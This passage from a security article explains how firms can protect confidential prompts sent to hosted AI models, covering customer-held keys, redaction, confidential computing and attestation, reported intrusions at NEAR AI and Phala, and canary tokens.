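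A list of sub-processors is more useful if it shows what data each supplier receives. Mixpanel, the analytics company that lost data about OpenAI's customers in a 2025 breach, held no prompts, passwords or API keys, according to OpenAI. But the breach may have affected some people who had only sent a ticket to ChatGPT's help centre. Even names and email addresses can help a criminal write a convincing message to the engineers who hold a firm's API keys.

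A private network link carries requests between the firm and its cloud provider without crossing the public internet. The firm can often also restrict its API keys to that link, which may be the larger benefit because a stolen key then won't work from elsewhere.

#### Why customer-held keys protect only stored text

With customer-held keys, the provider encrypts each stored file with a separate data key, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key. To open a file, the provider's software must send a request to the key service to decrypt the data key. The customer can refuse all further requests at any time, which makes the stored files and their backups unreadable even to the provider.

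*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that a prompt still sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. If the mining company's buyer asks about the supply contract, the customer's key protects only the copy of the question that the provider saves. An intruder who copies requests as they arrive, as in the largest theft Dragos found, can read them without the key.

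### Removing secrets before sending

A firm doesn't have to trust the provider with information it leaves out of the prompt. Before the prompt is sent, redaction software looks for sensitive details and replaces each with a placeholder such as "[COMPANY_1]". It keeps a table of the replacements on the firm's own systems and uses it to restore the original details in the answer.

This works best for passwords and access keys, which often have a recognisable format and which a model rarely needs. In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) recommends blocking them on the employee's laptop, before a prompt reaches any other system. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that does this, but the argument about timing is sound because thieves increasingly use software to try stolen keys. In one case that Microsoft observed, an AI agent took about five minutes to go from searching public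 code to removing data from a company's store of secrets, so replacing a leaked key the next morning may be much too late.

Many firms would rather redact on a central gateway, a server that all AI requests pass through, because it's easier to maintain than software on every laptop. But the gateway then holds the unredacted prompts and perhaps the replacement table. Microsoft (2026) described three compromises of servers that handle AI work. These servers exposed assets such as database passwords and keys for model providers. Microsoft advises firms to restrict administrators' access and watch for unusual activity from the gateway.

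#### A drilling report

Business secrets are harder to remove than passwords because the question often depends on them. Suppose a geologist at an invented company, Tolvane Copper, wants help with this sentence:

"Tolvane Copper's hole TC-47, at 23.41° S, 68.95° W, cut 62 metres averaging 1.9% copper from a depth of 412 metres."

An ordinary filter would send:

"[COMPANY_1]'s hole [HOLE_1], at 23.41° S, 68.95° W, cut 62 metres averaging 1.9% copper from a depth of 412 metres."

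Anyone who reads this can look up the coordinates on a public map of mining licences and find the licence holder. If the filter also removes the coordinates, a rival with holes nearby might still recognise the deposit from the depth and grade. Tolvane may also announce the results from one of its holes later. If the filter replaces the company's name with the same placeholder in every report, a reader who matches those results to a stolen report can tell which of the other reports are Tolvane's.

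Removing the depth and grade would leave almost nothing to ask about. For some calculations, the software can disguise the numbers instead. The average grade of several sections of a hole, with grades *gᵢ* and lengths *lᵢ*, is

average = Σ(*gᵢ* × *lᵢ*) ÷ Σ*lᵢ*.

If the software multiplies every grade by a secret number *k*, the average is also multiplied by *k*, and the software can divide the model's answer by *k* to get the true average. With *k* = 0.6, the model receives 1.14% copper instead of 1.9%. This doesn't work if the geologist asks whether the deposit is worth mining, because the model would be assessing a much poorer deposit. Anyone who reads the scaled grades and learns one true grade can also calculate *k* and recover the rest.

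#### Missed details and worse answers

Even a good detector misses some secrets. If it finds each one with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it removes all *n* secrets in a document is *rⁿ*. A detector that finds 95% of secrets will remove all 20 secrets from a document only 36% of the time. One that finds 99% will do so 82% of the time.

In *PAPILLON*, Siyan and colleagues (2024) had a small model on a trusted machine rewrite each prompt without personal details. They sent the rewritten prompt to a stronger hosted model, and the small model used the reply to write the final answer. Their best system kept answers at high quality for 85.5% of requests, but 7.5% of the private details still reached the hosted model.

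That measure counts details that a filter should have removed, so it misses the problem in the drilling report, where the remaining text reveals the secret. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They assumed an attacker already knew a few facts about a person, used those facts to find that person's redacted record, and measured what else the attacker could learn. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical cases.

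Both studies concerned people, so a mining company would have to write its own rules for ore grades and test them on its own reports. Although redaction is a poor way to make a drill log safe to send, it works well for removing passwords, client names and bid prices that the model doesn't need.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a hosted model read the whole drill log without letting the company that runs the machine read it. The model processes the log in an isolated area of memory called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware encrypts this memory and blocks other programs and the machine's administrators from reading it.

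Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a customer can check that a provider is using it. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The server's processor starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. It encrypts that machine's memory with a key that stays on the chip, and records a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The GPU proves, with a key built into it, that it is genuine and in confidential mode. The two chips then encrypt the data they send each other.
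3. The customer's software sends a fresh random number and asks what is running.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that contains the fingerprint, the random number and a public encryption key created inside the protected machine. This signed proof is called remote attestation.
5. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches software whose code the provider has published. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old certificate.
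6. The customer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the protected machine can decrypt it, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back.

If all of this works, a reseller that passes on the text can't read it, and neither can the provider's staff or the cloud company that owns the data center. The provider also has no readable prompt to hand over in response to a subpoena. It still knows who the customer is, when requests arrive and how large they are.

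Attestation proves which code is running, but somebody has to read that code to find out whether it saves prompts or has a flaw. This is why Cohere, which added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026, plans to publish the software that runs its models. Outside auditors could then confirm that it doesn't log or export customers' data, Kerner reports.

#### Speed and choice of models

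Confidential computing slows the model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a loss of speed below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, so requests that need more calculation per transfer slow down less. Several of the researchers worked for Phala, which sells confidential computing, but a separate group, Chrapek and colleagues (2025), measured a similar loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

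If a server produces 7% less text in the same time, each token costs about 7.5% more, which would raise a price of $3 per million tokens to roughly $3.23. Neither study tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so a firm should run its own test before assuming the same slowdown for a model with trillions.

The limited choice of models is a bigger drawback for many firms. Providers that specialise in confidential computing, such as Phala and NEAR AI, mostly run open-weight models. Together they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, according to Miller. OpenAI and Anthropic have published plans for confidential processing, which OpenAI said in November it was testing.

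#### Physical attacks

In 2025, several groups of researchers broke this kind of protection by attaching a device to the wires between a server's processor and its memory. That traffic is encrypted, but patterns in it revealed secret values, including the key that signs the certificates. With that key, an attacker can run the model on an unprotected machine and still show customers a valid certificate.

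After WireTap, one of these attacks, broke Intel's older SGX technology, Phala (2025) replaced SGX with newer Intel and Nvidia systems. *TEE.fail* (2025), published within a month, used similar equipment, costing less than $1,000, to attack newer memory and the newer Intel technology. It showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protection as well.

These attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote attacker can't carry them out. But confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the company operating the machine, which has that access or can easily get it. A firm worried about a dishonest provider therefore has to consider where the servers are and who can open them. A large cloud company's guarded data centre is much safer in this respect than a small host in a shared building.

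### The NEAR AI and Phala incidents

Two companies that sell confidential computing reported intrusions in November 2026. At NEAR AI, the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, to run code on one of the company's servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on 8 November as the server processed them, "including requests running in confidential mode".

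Miller traces the attack to two mistakes. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can also run code an attacker sends it. An administrator's password is supposed to protect that function, but NEAR AI had never set one. The company's proxy, the program that receives requests from outside, was also supposed to block access to the function, but a flaw let the attacker through.

The isolation kept the machine's operator out, as designed. It couldn't protect prompts from someone running code inside the protected area, where prompts have to be readable. A customer who checked the certificate would have received correct proof that the server was running the published software, but that software contained the flaw.

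The protected server still exposed less than an older system that lacked the protection. The intruder reached 18 AI agents on the older system and took their chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR AI reported that the intruder could have seen requests in progress on the protected server, but it found no sign that anyone had opened stored chats or users' uploaded files. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

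Phala was not fully using the protection when it was breached. Miller, drawing partly on Phala's own report, says the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware, and that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly. A software developer had previously reported similar problems at Phala.

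Based on a post on X, Miller also names Phala as apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. This fits OpenRouter's traffic figures, which show it sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and then none after 11 November. The customers behind this traffic had bought access through OpenRouter and would generally have relied on it to check any certificate.

This was Phala's second incident of the year. In June, Phala reported that a flaw in its management interface had let an attacker add a start-up script to customers' protected machines. Saving the script restarted the machine and ran the script, which gave the attacker the customers' secrets. Neither the hardware nor the attestation system had failed. The flaw didn't affect customers who managed their encryption keys by a different method.

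All three intrusions exploited ordinary software or settings around the hardware, which suggests that buyers should worry about those before they worry about devices attached to memory wires. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, done in 2025, and of no bug bounty programme that covers it.

Volunteers have found some of the problems. The company teemoon noticed in August that NEAR AI's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the two steps that turned this weakness into an attack. Another researcher found that Venice, a reseller of confidential models, could replace the key used to encrypt an answer and so read the answer. Four earlier reviews, including Miller's own, had missed that flaw. A firm that wants to rely on confidential computing should ask who has audited the provider's software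 and settings, and have its own software check the certificate before sending a prompt.

### Planting canary tokens

A customer can copy Dragos' method on a small scale and plant canary tokens, or fake secrets, in its own prompts.

Unique hostnames are the easiest kind to make. NVIDIA explains that a service such as Thinkst Canary generates a hostname that appears nowhere else and sends an alert when any computer looks it up. There is a free version, but a firm may prefer to use its own domain because a careful thief could learn to recognise a well-known service's addresses.

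A fake cloud key gives stronger evidence, but it must be useless to a thief. ai.rud.is (2026) describes bait credentials whose access policy denied every action. Thieves took them in three waves and made 25 requests to Amazon's cloud, which refused them all. The requests gave the owner a record of what the thieves had tried to do.

As in Dragos' experiment, each token should go into only one recorded request. The firm also needs a comparison token that passes through the same laptops and gateway but never leaves the company. If somebody uses it, the leak is probably internal. The firm's redaction software will probably recognise a fake key and remove it, so the test needs an exception to that filter.

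Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, recommends starting with a few clearly named tokens in high-risk places, with automatic alerts and a planned response. The plan matters because an alert may arrive months after the request, when nobody remembers the test. If someone uses a token, the firm should stop using that route and replace any real passwords it has sent the same way.

How often a firm sends tokens affects its chance of detecting a short theft. If an intruder copies all of a provider's traffic for two hours, a firm that sends one token a day at a random time has only about an 8% chance of sending one during the theft. Sending one every hour ensures that the intruder copies at least one, but the firm will detect the theft only if the intruder tries to use it.

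The lack of an alarm therefore proves little. The provider may be storing prompts that nobody has read yet, and a rival who wanted only the drill log would not set off an alarm, as in Dragos' experiment. Tolvane could instead plant an invented drill result and watch for licence applications nearby, but an application could have many other explanations, and one of Tolvane's own geologists might mistake the invented result for a real one.
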